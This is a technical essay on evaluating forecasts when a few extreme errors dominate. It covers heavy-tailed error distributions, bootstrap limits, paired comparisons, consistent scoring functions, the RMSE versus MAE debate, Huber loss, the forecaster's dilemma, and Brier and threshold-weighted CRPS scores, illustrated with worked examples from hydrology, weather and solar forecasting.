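*Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (Taddy, Lopes and Gardner, 2016) explains that when the variance is infinite, an average converges more slowly than 1/√n, the usual standard errors tend to be too small, and a normal approximation is invalid even in very large samples. If the errors have a tail index α of 3, the sampling error of the MSE shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases instead of four.

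The bootstrap does not solve this problem. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that when the variance is infinite, the bootstrap distribution of an average can remain random however large the sample is, so two evaluators with separate, very large samples could reach different conclusions about the uncertainty of the same score. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, showed that in such cases a few extreme values determine how the bootstrap behaves.

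Most real errors have some physical limit, so their moments are finite, but Taddy and colleagues warn that a nearly infinite variance also has important consequences. They studied weekly spending by eBay users in 174 groups of 1 to 30 million people each. In a typical group, fewer than 0.05% of users spent more than $2,000, but they accounted for 20% of the spending. For two-thirds of the groups, the fitted tail implied an infinite variance, so an average may be unstable even when it covers millions of cases.

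Their remedy is to use the ordinary average below a high threshold u and a fitted curve above it. For a sample of n values with m of them above u:

Estimated mean = [sum of values below u + m × (u + σ/(1 − ξ))] / n

Here σ and ξ are the scale and tail index of a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for amounts above a high threshold, and ξ must be below 1. To estimate an MSE this way, an evaluator would use squared errors as the values. Taddy and colleagues also improve the estimate of ξ by using similar data from the past. An evaluator with a few large errors would probably need to do the same. M's five large errors are all 10, so on their own they give no basis for estimating how often an error of 20 would occur.

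### Evidence from rivers, and dependent cases

Hydrologists have measured how much their scores depend on a few days. *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes* (Knoben, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier findings that 10 of about 4,000 time steps produced some 70% of a model's total error in one river basin. In many of 671 basins across the contiguous United States, fewer than 20 days out of 15 years produced half of the total error.

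Clark and colleagues (2021) studied the effect on the NSE and KGE in the same 671 basins by combining the bootstrap with the jackknife, which leaves out one part of the data at a time. In most basins, the resulting tolerance interval was wider than 0.10 for either score. According to Knoben and colleagues, that width far exceeds the differences that other hydrologists often treat as meaningful. Evaluators can run the calculation with the free R package *gumboot* (RDocumentation, 2025).

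Consecutive days of river flow are not independent, so a bootstrap that draws single days breaks up floods and usually makes the score look too certain. The block bootstrap draws longer stretches instead. Knoben and colleagues drew whole water years (October to September) to build 1,000 artificial records for each basin. For a learned world model, the natural block may be a whole robot episode, because errors within an episode affect one another.

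Grouping cases into blocks can change the result considerably. Suppose M's five missed events all belonged to one storm. Their squared errors then count as a single failure, and a block bootstrap would leave out that storm in about 37% of resamples, just as with G's bad case. If the evaluator computes n_eff from the total squared error of each block instead of each case, n_eff falls from 5 to 1, and the relative standard error rises from about 45% to nearly 100%.

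Knoben and colleagues used these intervals to compare 36 simple river models in 555 basins. They counted a model as equivalent to the best one in a basin if its KGE was inside the best model's 5th-to-95th-percentile interval. A set of four models then included the best model or an equivalent in 95% of the basins, and a set of ten did so in all of them. Picking only the highest KGE in each basin would have selected almost every model at least once. In seven basins all 36 models were equivalent, including Millers Creek in Texas, where irregular floods dominate the score.

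But the number of equivalent models may be too high. Two models scored on the same years will often both do badly in the same flood year, so their scores can have wide, overlapping intervals even if one model is better in every year. Knoben and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated the uncertainty only for the best-scoring model, and they suggest comparing the full distributions of scores. That comparison would still not account for the models being scored on the same years.

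### Comparing two forecasters on the same cases

A paired comparison avoids this problem. It subtracts one forecaster's squared error from the other's in each case, then takes the average difference and its standard error. Subtracting D's squared error from M's gives +51 at the five events that M missed, −49 at the five that it predicted, and zero elsewhere. The average is 0.01, with a standard error of 0.16. Treating the two MSEs as independent would have given 0.27. Even the smaller standard error is 16 times the average difference, so these data do not show which forecaster has the lower MSE.

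When cases are dependent, the evaluator should draw the same blocks of cases for both forecasters and recalculate the difference in score each time. The Diebold–Mariano test, a common alternative, divides the average difference by a standard error that allows for dependence. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) applied the test to 100,000 simulated cases with a score restricted to high values. Raising the threshold from the 87.5th to the 97.5th percentile cut the test statistic for an ideal forecaster against climatology from 44.7 to 21.7. The sample size was the same, but fewer cases contributed to the score.

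A statistically significant difference between two forecasts can still depend on a small fraction of the cases. If a million paired score differences follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.02 standard deviations, that average is 20 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Yet removing the 1% of cases that most favour the winner would reverse the result. The standard error measures how much the average would vary between random samples, so it shrinks as the sample grows, but the effect of removing the most favourable 1% does not.

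In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), Broderick, Giordano and Meager developed a fast way to search for small groups of observations that strongly influence a result. They found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse some results of high-profile economics studies, even when the standard errors were small.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to chatbot rankings. It estimates how strongly each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking exactly. The recalculation confirms any reversal reported, although the search may miss others. On an older data set from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model. In both votes,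 the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

This test is deliberately harsh, and failing it doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong. It is useful because it identifies which cases to inspect. Huang and colleagues read the two decisive votes and found them atypical. Someone evaluating a world model could check whether a decisive failure came from the model or from a faulty sensor.

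### What trimming and rank correlation hide

When a few errors dominate, it is tempting to make the score less sensitive to them. Trimming removes the largest errors. Winsorizing keeps those cases but replaces any error above a limit with the limit. The effect on the MSE of the four forecasters depends heavily on the choice:

| Treatment of errors | M | D | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
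| Limit of 20 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Limit of 5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Worst 1% removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D has the lowest MSE without treatment, G has the lowest with either limit, and all four are perfect after trimming. Taddy and colleagues likewise object that winsorized estimates are very sensitive to the threshold. Trimming makes ordinary performance easier to see, and a trimmed score would be reasonable to report alongside the full score for someone interested in quiet days. Used alone, it leaves out the errors that matter most here. An evaluator with independent evidence that a reading is bad should correct or exclude it for that reason, whatever the size of the error.

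Rank correlation replaces each forecast and each outcome with its position in the sorted list and correlates the positions. Casati notes that ranks reduce the effect of large values and remove bias. Using ranks raises G's correlation from 0.72 to 0.95, which better reflects how well it orders the cases. M missed half of the events, and its correlation stays at 0.71.

Rank correlation, however, hardly reflects the size of an error. If G had predicted 30,000 instead of 30, its ordinary correlation would have dropped to about zero, but its rank correlation would still have been 0.95. A planner that took that forecast literally could do enormous damage. In real data, quiet cases usually differ slightly from one another, and since they make up most of the list, a rank correlation over all cases largely measures whether the forecaster put the quiet ones in the right order.

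### Studying the whole distribution of scores

Taillardat and colleagues propose keeping all the individual scores and examining how they are distributed in extreme cases. They use the CRPS, which scores forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. Some very different forecasts of extremes can have almost the same average CRPS. In one of their examples, a forecaster who halves both the scale and the tail index of the true distribution gets the same expected CRPS as one who multiplies both by about 1.6.

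When the outcome y is far above nearly everything in the forecast distribution, the CRPS is approximately y − c, where c depends only on the forecast. The score then mostly reflects how extreme the outcome was. If the forecaster issues the same long-run distribution every time (climatology), the scores above a high threshold follow the same generalized Pareto tail as the outcomes.

Their method measures how far another forecaster's scores depart from that pattern:

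1. Choose a high threshold and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the outcomes above it.
2. Collect the forecaster's CRPS values for those cases and sort them.
3. Measure the gap between their distribution and the fitted one with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up squared differences between cumulative probabilities.
4. Convert the statistic to a p-value, p, do the same for climatology, and report 1 − p/p_clim.

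The index is 0 for climatology, and if the forecasts are calibrated, a higher value indicates more information about extremes. If they aren't, the index can rank a worse forecaster higher, because any departure from the climatological pattern raises it, even one that makes the forecasts worse. In a simulation with a million cases, a forecaster who exaggerated every expected value by 50% ranked first, ahead of the ideal forecaster, and Taillardat and colleagues had to disqualify it as uncalibrated. When they applied the index to forecasts of six-hour rainfall, the methods that treated heavy rain specially scored highest.

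The index also depends on the number of cases, because a p-value reflects sample size as well as the size of the difference. With enough extreme cases, even a slight difference would push the index towards 1. With only a handful, there is little data to fit, so the index may suit a weather service with long records but few people testing a robot for a few weeks.

### Failures that have not happened yet

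All of these methods need at least one failure in the sample. If n independent trials contain none, the evaluator can still limit how common failures are. With a true failure rate of p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the limit 3/n comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and demonstrating a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. With one failure in the sample, as for G, the limit is about 4.7/n.

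The bound limits only the frequency of failures, not their size. If every failure were an error of 30, a failure rate of 0.3% would add 0.003 × 900 = 2.7 to the MSE, so a forecaster with no failures in 1,000 cases could still have a higher long-run MSE than any forecaster in the example. If failures can be any size, having none in the sample puts no upper limit on the long-run MSE.

The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match those of later use, that the failure rate stays constant, and that the evaluator would have noticed a failure. Developers who fix a failure and then repeat the same trials cannot count the repeats as new evidence. Independence is perhaps the easiest assumption to overlook. If 1,000 predictions come from 20 robot episodes, and predictions within an episode tend to fail together, n is closer to 20 than to 1,000. With n = 20, the upper limit on the share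 of episodes with a failure is about 14%.

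## Choosing a score that fits what the forecast is for

Even with enough cases to estimate a score precisely, an evaluator has to decide which score to use. A single-number forecast summarises what the forecaster thinks might happen, and different users need different summaries. A reservoir manager needs daily numbers that add up to a sensible monthly total, while someone building a flood wall needs a number that the water will rarely exceed. The evaluator should work out which quantity the user needs, then choose a score that is best on average when the forecaster reports that quantity.

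### Scores for the mean, the median and quantiles

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls such a score consistent. Let F be the forecaster's probability distribution for the outcome Y, let T(F) be the quantity requested, and let S(x, y) be the penalty for forecasting x when y happens. The score S is consistent for T if

E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every F and every x

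where E is the average over outcomes drawn from F. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error for the median. A quantile at level α is a value that the outcome stays at or below with probability α. The usual score for it, the quantile loss, charges α for each unit by which the forecast was too low and 1 − α for each unit by which it was too high.

Suppose there is a 90% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of 10. For a forecast x between 0 and 10, the expected losses are:

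Squared error: 0.9x² + 0.1(10 − x)² = (x − 1)² + 9

Absolute error: 0.9x + 0.1(10 − x) = 1 + 0.8x

95% quantile loss: 0.9 × 0.05x + 0.1 × 0.95(10 − x) = 0.95 − 0.05x

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | 95% quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 (the mean) | 9 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 10 (the 95% quantile) | 90 | 9 | 0.45 |

All three forecasts come from the same knowledge, and each has the lowest loss in one column. The reservoir manager needs the mean, because daily means add up to the expected total. Over thirty such days that total is 30, whereas the thirty medians add up to 0. The median suits someone who loses the same amount for each unit of error in either direction. If each unit of underforecast is k times as harmful as a unit of overforecast, the right forecast is the quantile at level k/(k + 1). The 95% quantile therefore suits a user for whom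 underforecasts are 19 times as harmful.

Correlation is not consistent for any of these quantities. Suppose the chance of a 10 is 10% on some days and 50% on others, so that the means are 1 and 5. A forecaster who reports 1 and 5 gets exactly the same correlation as one who reports 0 and 10, or 100 and 101, because a rising straight-line function can turn any of these pairs into any other, and correlation is unaffected by such a change. More generally, any set of forecasts that is a rising straight-line function of the means achieves the highest possible correlation. According to *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data*, researchers in many fields still use correlation to measure accuracy despite repeated advice against it.

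Gneiting simulates what happens when the score does not match the quantity reported. On each of 100,000 days, the value of a volatile asset is the square of a normally distributed number whose variance changes daily. One forecaster, the statistician, knows each day's variance and forecasts the true mean. An optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Relative error here is the size of the error divided by the forecast.

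| Forecaster | MSE | MAE | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing about any particular day, has the lowest MAE, and the optimist has the lowest relative error. If the statistician had known that MAE would decide the contest, she could have reported the median, which is 0.455 times the mean, and reduced her MAE to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that evaluators should tell forecasters in advance either which score they will use or which quantity they want forecast. For a learned model, the training loss specifies the quantity. A model trained on squared error learns to predict means, so ranking by MAE puts it at a disadvantage against a model trained on absolute error.

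Consistency ensures that nobody can expect to beat a forecaster who reports the true quantity, but it does not determine how two imperfect forecasters rank. Like MSE, the QLIKE score, y/x − ln(y/x) − 1, is consistent for the mean of a positive quantity. The pessimist was well ahead of the optimist on MSE. But the asset's long-run average value is 1, so the pessimist's expected QLIKE is worse than the optimist's by 20 − 0.2 − ln 100, or about 15. Choosing between two scores that are consistent for the same quantity requires knowing more about the user.

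### From costs to a score

In the earlier example of three forecasters and ten rare events, M misses half the events, D understates them all and E exaggerates them all. An alarm sounds when the forecast is 5 or more. Suppose each event without an alarm costs 100, each alarm costs 5 whether or not an event follows, and responding to an alarm prevents the whole loss.

| Forecast | MSE | MAE | Average 95% quantile loss | Missed events | Alarms | Total cost |
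|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 5 | 5 | 525 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.067 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

Ranking the forecasters by cost reverses their ranking by MSE. Using D costs as much as having no forecast at all, while using E costs the same as a perfect forecast would. M has the best MAE, so each of the three forecasters ranks first on at least one measure.

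If a miss costs L and an alarm costs C, the total cost is 5L + 5C for M, 10L for D and 10C for E. E is cheapest whenever an alarm costs less than a miss. With these costs, the MSE order returns only if an alarm costs more than a miss, and then a sensible user would ignore even a perfectly reliable alarm. The MSE order could also return if the user prepares in proportion to the forecast and the loss grows with the square of the mismatch, because MSE then measures the cost directly.

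*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2021) describes a result that explains the disagreement. Any consistent score for a mean or a quantile is a weighted average of elementary scores, each of which measures the loss from one simple decision. For squared error, each decision belongs to a user who acts if the forecast exceeds their own threshold θ. The user loses |y − θ| when the forecast x and the outcome y fall on opposite sides of θ, and nothing otherwise. Adding up these losses over evenly spread thresholds gives (x − y)²/2. E's penalty for forecasting 20 before a 10 therefore comes entirely from users with thresholds between 10 and 20, who act when they should not. The user in the table has a threshold of 5 and loses nothing from that error.

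The 95% quantile loss ranks the forecasts in the same order as the costs, as expected for this user. Protection costs 5 and an unprotected event costs 100, so protection is worth buying when the probability of an event exceeds 5%, which is when the 95% quantile reaches the size of the event. In the earlier example, with its 10% chance of a 10, going without protection costs 10 on average, compared with 5 for protection. The quantile forecast of 10 would lead the user to buy protection, but the mean of 1 and the median of 0 would not.

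### Averaging skill over many series

Averaging a score over many series can change what the best forecast is. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, prove this for the common practice of averaging the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (the MSE skill score against the sample mean) across series. The best forecast is then a weighted mean of the possible series. Each series is weighted by 1 divided by the sum of its values' squared distances from their average, so highly variable series count for less.

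The effect can be large. Suppose a forecaster must predict two days of river flow. The first day's flow will be 0, and the second day's will be 2 in a calm spell or 20 in a flood, with equal probability. The sums of squared distances are 2 and 200, so the flood has a hundredth of the weight. The mean for the second day is 11, but the forecast that maximises average skill is

(2 × 1/2 + 20 × 1/200) / (1/2 + 1/200) ≈ 2.2

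This forecast has an expected skill of 0.20, while forecasting the true mean of 11 has an expected skill of −19.45. Someone who scores a world model by its average skill per episode could therefore select a model that treats every episode as quiet.

### Blurred forecasts and displaced features

On a map, squared error also favours forecasts that look unlike any real weather. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in the first of two neighbouring cells and none in the second. One forecaster predicts the right amount in the wrong cell, another predicts no rain, and a third predicts 5 mm in each cell. The last two columns give the fractions skill score, explained below, for events of 8 mm or more.

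| Forecast | First cell | Second cell | MSE | Fractions score, single cells | Fractions score, both cells together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| No rain | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The displaced forecast has twice the MSE of a forecast of no rain because it is penalized once for missing the rain and again for putting it in the wrong place. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It also affects MAE, which is 10 mm for the displaced forecast and 5 mm for the others.

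Blurring is the right choice for a forecaster who wants a low MSE and cannot tell which of two cells will get 10 mm of rain. If the cells are equally likely, forecasting the mean of 5 mm in each always gives an MSE of 25. Picking a cell at random gives an MSE of 0 half the time and 100 the other half, or 50 on average. But a user whose drains overflow at 8 mm would get no warning from the blurred forecast, even though one of the cells was certain to overflow.

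Neighbourhood scores reduce the double penalty by comparing areas instead of single points. The fractions skill score (FSS) is the most widely used. The evaluator marks each cell as an event or not, calculates the fraction of events in the neighbourhood around each cell, and compares the forecast fractions f with the observed fractions o:

FSS = 2Σfo / (Σf² + Σo²)

The score runs from 0 to 1. If both cells are in one neighbourhood, the displaced forecast has the right fraction, 0.5, and scores 1. Whether it deserves a perfect score depends on the use. A regional flood service could send crews to either cell, but a robot that reaches into the wrong cell for a cup will miss it. The neighbourhood should be no larger than the displacement the user can tolerate.

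*Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score* shows mathematically that a forecaster can sometimes raise FSS by predicting events too often. If the forecast and observed fractions have a correlation of 0.5 and the same standard deviation, equal to the observed mean, FSS is highest when the forecaster predicts events 30% too often. This raises FSS only from 0.75 to 0.77, but the gain grows as the correlation falls. The paper recommends percentile thresholds, which define an event as, say, the wettest 1% of cells in each field. With these thresholds, the score ignores overall intensity, which removes the incentive to overpredict but would also make both D and E look perfect.

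Percentile thresholds do not work for yes-or-no outcomes, for which the paper recommends the Brier divergence skill score. This score compares the squared error of the fractions with that of an independent reference forecast. Forecasters cannot improve it by predicting too many events, but they can gain more from blurring than they can on FSS. At a correlation of 0.5, reducing the spread of the fractions raises the Brier divergence skill score by about 0.1, roughly ten times the gain on FSS. Neither score completely removes the double penalty.

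### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Much of the published argument about RMSE and MAE concerns which is the better average error, with little reference to what anyone will do with the forecasts. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, call RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error because it depends on three things: the average size of the errors, how much their sizes vary, and the square root of the number of errors. An identity in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* separates the first two:

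RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

For normal errors, MAE² makes up 64% of RMSE². For the five days of rainfall it makes up 28%, and for M only 0.5%, so M's RMSE comes almost entirely from the difference between its few large errors and its many zeros. Willmott, Matsuura and Robeson pointed out in Eos in 2017 that RMSE can rise while MAE falls, and that RMSE can be as high as √n × MAE when a single case contains all the error. Forecaster G is at that limit because its only error in 1,000 cases is a false alarm of 30, which gives it an MAE of 0.03 and an RMSE of 0.95.

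Chai and Draxler (2014) defended RMSE in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*. Willmott and Matsuura had constructed sets of four errors whose MAE was always 2 while the RMSE ranged from 2 to 4. Chai and Draxler replied that this proves only that the two measures differ, since MAE can also vary while RMSE stays fixed. They also simulated normal errors in samples of 4 to 1,000,000, and found that the RMSE was within about 5% of its true value by a sample size of 100 and stabilized in larger samples. RMSE's upper limit grows with sample size, but RMSE itself need not. The simulation answers the objection about sample size for normal errors, but not for errors with tails so heavy that the sample RMSE can keep rising.

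The weakest part of Chai and Draxler's case for RMSE is the assumption of normal errors. They say that model errors are likely to be normal, but in the comparison of modelled and satellite-measured nitrogen dioxide that they cite, the RMSE was 1.63 to 2.29 times the MAE, well above the 1.25 of normal errors. They also allow evaluators to discard outliers several orders of magnitude larger than the other errors, particularly in small samples, but this has the same drawback as trimming. Their better argument is that RMSE gives more weight to unfavourable conditions. They recommend reporting several measures, including RMSE and MAE.

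Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, considers the choice a false dichotomy. If errors are independent and normal, the model most likely to have produced the data is the one with the lowest RMSE. If they are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the most likely model is the one with the lowest MAE. When neither distribution fits, Hodson suggests transforming the data, using more robust measures or building a likelihood that matches the errors. Published scores allow a rough check of which distribution fits better. With both centred on zero and fitted to the same errors, the Laplace fits better when RMSE/MAE exceeds √(2e/π), or about 1.32.

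Hodson's criterion concerns which model the data support, and it can conflict with what the user needs. The conflict is rare when the distribution of possible outcomes is symmetric, because the mean and median are equal. Daily rainfall is often closer to exponential, and the median of an exponential distribution is 31% below its mean. A reservoir manager who chose MAE because the errors looked Laplacian would favour forecasts that add up to far too little water. In verification, users should first choose between the mean and median based on what the forecast is for.

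The ratio of the two measures is worth reporting because it is a useful warning of large errors. Hodson also thinks that reporting both measures can confuse readers when the evidence clearly supports one, but an evaluator can avoid this by stating beforehand which measure will decide the ranking.

### Huber loss as a compromise

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology faced this choice when it compared its meteorologists' temperature forecasts with automated ones. Taggart, who works there, reports that the bureau had never told forecasters which quantity to give. A team at the bureau had anecdotal evidence that the public tolerated errors of about 1 °C, disliked errors of 4 or 5 °C, and regarded 9 °C as not much worse than 8 °C. The team wrote down two preferences: five errors of 1 °C over four perfect forecasts and one error of 4 °C, and a 9 °C error followed by a perfect forecast over errors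 of 8 °C and 4 °C.

| Score | Five errors of 1 °C | Four perfect, one error of 4 °C | One error of 9 °C, one perfect | Errors of 8 °C and 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6 |
| MSE | 1 | 3.2 | 40.5 | 40 |
| Average Huber loss | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11.25 | 13.5 |

MAE violates the first preference and MSE violates the second. Huber loss satisfies both. It is quadratic for errors up to a limit a and linear beyond it:

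Loss = ½e² if |e| ≤ a, and a|e| − ½a² otherwise

The bureau chose a = 3 for daily maximum temperature and later used different limits for other variables, including wind. The procedure is worth copying even where Huber loss is unsuitable, because users can list the outcomes they prefer more easily than they can provide a formula.

Huber loss is consistent for a quantity between the median and the mean. In the case with a 90% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of 10, setting a = 3 makes the best forecast 1/3. The best forecast would still be 1/3 if the rare outcome were 1,000 instead of 10, although the mean would rise to 100. Taggart presents this insensitivity to the tails as an advantage when they are hard to model, but it is a serious drawback for a user whose losses depend on how extreme the rare outcome is.

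### Calibration, consistency and correlation in solar forecasts

Researchers who do not know their users cannot derive a score from those users' costs. In *Potential root mean square error skill score*, Mayer and Yang (2024) discuss this problem for solar power, where regional grids in China penalise forecast errors under four different schemes. They used 32,400 combinations of physical models to convert the same kind of day-ahead weather forecast into solar panel output, and each combination produced a year of forecasts at 15-minute intervals.

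No combination had both the lowest MAE and the lowest RMSE. The forecasts with the lowest RMSE varied too little, while those with the lowest MAE had a more realistic spread. Mayer and Yang therefore calculated the RMSE skill that each set would have after the best linear rescaling. The reference was the best mixture of climatology and persistence:

Potential skill = 1 − √[(1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²)]

Here ρ is the correlation between outcomes separated by the forecast's lead time.

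| Forecasts | Actual RMSE skill | Potential RMSE skill |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest RMSE | 36.13% | 36.42% |
| Lowest MAE | 33.65% | 36.07% |

Rescaling would reduce the gap from 2.48 percentage points to 0.35, so most of the first set's apparent advantage came from calibration for the chosen score. A gap of 2.48 points is substantial because the lowest actual skill among all the combinations was 27.26%.

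An MAE skill score treats the second set fairly only if the reference also suits MAE. In the rainfall example, the forecaster's MAE skill is 0.40 against the sample mean of 6 mm but only 0.25 against the sample median of 4 mm. Mayer and Yang also mention the option of requesting a whole probability distribution and scoring it with the CRPS, so that users can extract whichever quantity they need. They warn that a lower CRPS does not always lead to a lower MAE or MSE.

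Potential skill misses the same errors as correlation. Some solar forecasts with high potential skill were badly biased, and Mayer and Yang advise caution when the user needs a high or low quantile. Their data also lack the kind of error that dominates G's score, because a solar plant's output cannot fall below zero or exceed its capacity. D and E both have perfect potential skill, but a user who acted on the forecasts without rescaling them would pay 1,000 with D and 50 with E.

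## Scoring rare extremes without rewarding exaggeration

Someone who loses money only when an event happens may want to score forecasts only on the cases where one does. The table shows these scores for the four forecasters of ten rare events, and for a fifth who predicts 10 in all 1,000 cases.

| Forecast | MSE, all 1,000 cases | MSE, ten events only |
|---|---|---|
| M (misses half the events) | 0.50 | 50 |
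| D (predicts 3 at every event) | 0.49 | 49 |
| E (predicts 20 at every event) | 1.00 | 100 |
| G (one false alarm of 30) | 0.90 | 0 |
| Constant forecast of 10 | 99 | 0 |

The constant forecast gets a perfect score on the ten events, although it contains no information. With the earlier costs of 5 per alarm and 100 per missed event, a user who followed it would pay 5,000, five times as much as with no forecast. G also gets a perfect score, because its false alarm came in a quiet case.

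### The forecaster's dilemma

If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster who always predicts catastrophe does well and an honest one looks bad. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. To demonstrate it, they simulated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part of each outcome, which makes up a third of the variance. An "unconditional" forecaster always predicts 0, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast.

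| Forecaster | MSE, all outcomes | MSE, outcomes above 1.64 (the top 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores better on the top 5% of outcomes because much of any very high outcome was unpredictable. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster has predicted 0.67 on average and the extremist 3.17, which is slightly closer. The problem shrinks as predictability improves, and when most of the variance is predictable, the restricted scores rank the forecasters correctly.

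Squared error computed only on cases where the outcome exceeds a threshold t is consistent for the average of the outcomes that exceed t, not for the overall mean. If the outcome can only be 0 or 10 and t lies between them, that average is 10 whether the chance of a 10 is 10% or 0.1%.

Giving extreme outcomes extra weight rewards exaggeration, just as scoring only those outcomes does. Suppose an evaluator multiplies a proper score by 9 whenever an extreme event happens. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% then gets the best expected score by stating 0.1 × 9 / (0.1 × 9 + 0.9) = 50%.

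Selecting cases by the forecast is safer. When a calibrated forecaster's forecasts exceed a threshold, the outcomes in those cases match the forecasts on average. The constant forecast of 10 fails this check because the average outcome is 0.1.

### The Brier score

Another solution is to fix the event in advance, ask for its probability and score every case. Let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

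Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score for a stated probability p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q, so the score is proper. In the 1,000 cases with ten events, always stating 1% gives a Brier score of 0.0099. Always stating 100% gives 0.99, which is a skill score of −99 against the 1% forecast.

Two forecasters with the same Brier score can leave a particular user with very different costs. If M's forecasts are treated as probabilities of 0% and 100%, its five misses give a Brier score of 5/1,000 = 0.005. Another forecaster, who states 50% in 20 cases that include all ten events and 0% in the rest, also scores 20 × 0.25/1,000 = 0.005. But the user with the earlier costs, who should act on any probability above 5%, would pay 525 with M and 100 with the other forecaster. The scores tie because the Brier score gives equal weight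 to users with every alarm threshold from 0% to 100%.

In *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*, Fahad and Singh (2026) got different results when they scored only extreme cases and when they scored all cases. Their system uses machine learning to refine physics-based forecasts of weekly rainfall and temperature up to four weeks ahead. It had positive skill on 120 cases chosen because an extreme had occurred. But when they scored its probabilities of heavy rain in all cases, its Brier skill was close to zero after the first week. They concluded that the system was not ready to supply calibrated probabilities of rare events.

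A model scored on a yes/no event need not be trained on yes/no outcomes. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, compared models trained that way with models that learned a full distribution of wind speed or rainfall in southeastern France. The relative advantage of the full-distribution models grew as exceedances became rarer, because yes/no training discards how large each value was.

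### CRPS and threshold-weighted CRPS

The Brier score ignores how far an outcome passes the threshold. The CRPS scores the whole forecast distribution. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let 1{y ≤ z} be 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

For each z, the expression in the integral is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most z". The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds. The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) adds up only those above a chosen threshold t:

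twCRPS = ∫ from t to ∞ of [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

Suppose an outcome has a 10% chance of being 10 and a 90% chance of being 0. The honest forecast has F(z) = 0.9 between 0 and 10. Its CRPS is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 when the outcome is 0 and 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 when it is 10, which averages to 0.9 when weighted by their probabilities.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Expected twCRPS, t = 5 | CRPS when a 10 occurs |
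|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 0, 10% chance of 10 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 8.1 |
| Certainly 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Certainly 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

The honest forecast scores best on both proper scores, but it scores much worse than "certainly 10" if only the events are counted. The twCRPS avoids the dilemma because it weights thresholds rather than outcomes, so every case stays in the average, including those in which the forecaster predicted an extreme that did not occur.

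In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the twCRPS above 1.64 was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. The ranking is correct, but the first two scores are so close that separating them on real data would take many cases. Weighting doesn't make up for a small sample either. In their first experiments, significance tests based on weighted scores generally did no better than tests based on unweighted ones, and far into the tail the unweighted logarithmic score (minus the log of the forecast density at the outcome) was much better at detecting a wrong forecast. The reason to use a weighted score is that the user cares about only part of the distribution.

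Single-number forecasts have a weighted score too. Taggart proposed in 2022 to split squared error at a threshold and keep only the part above it:

(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊

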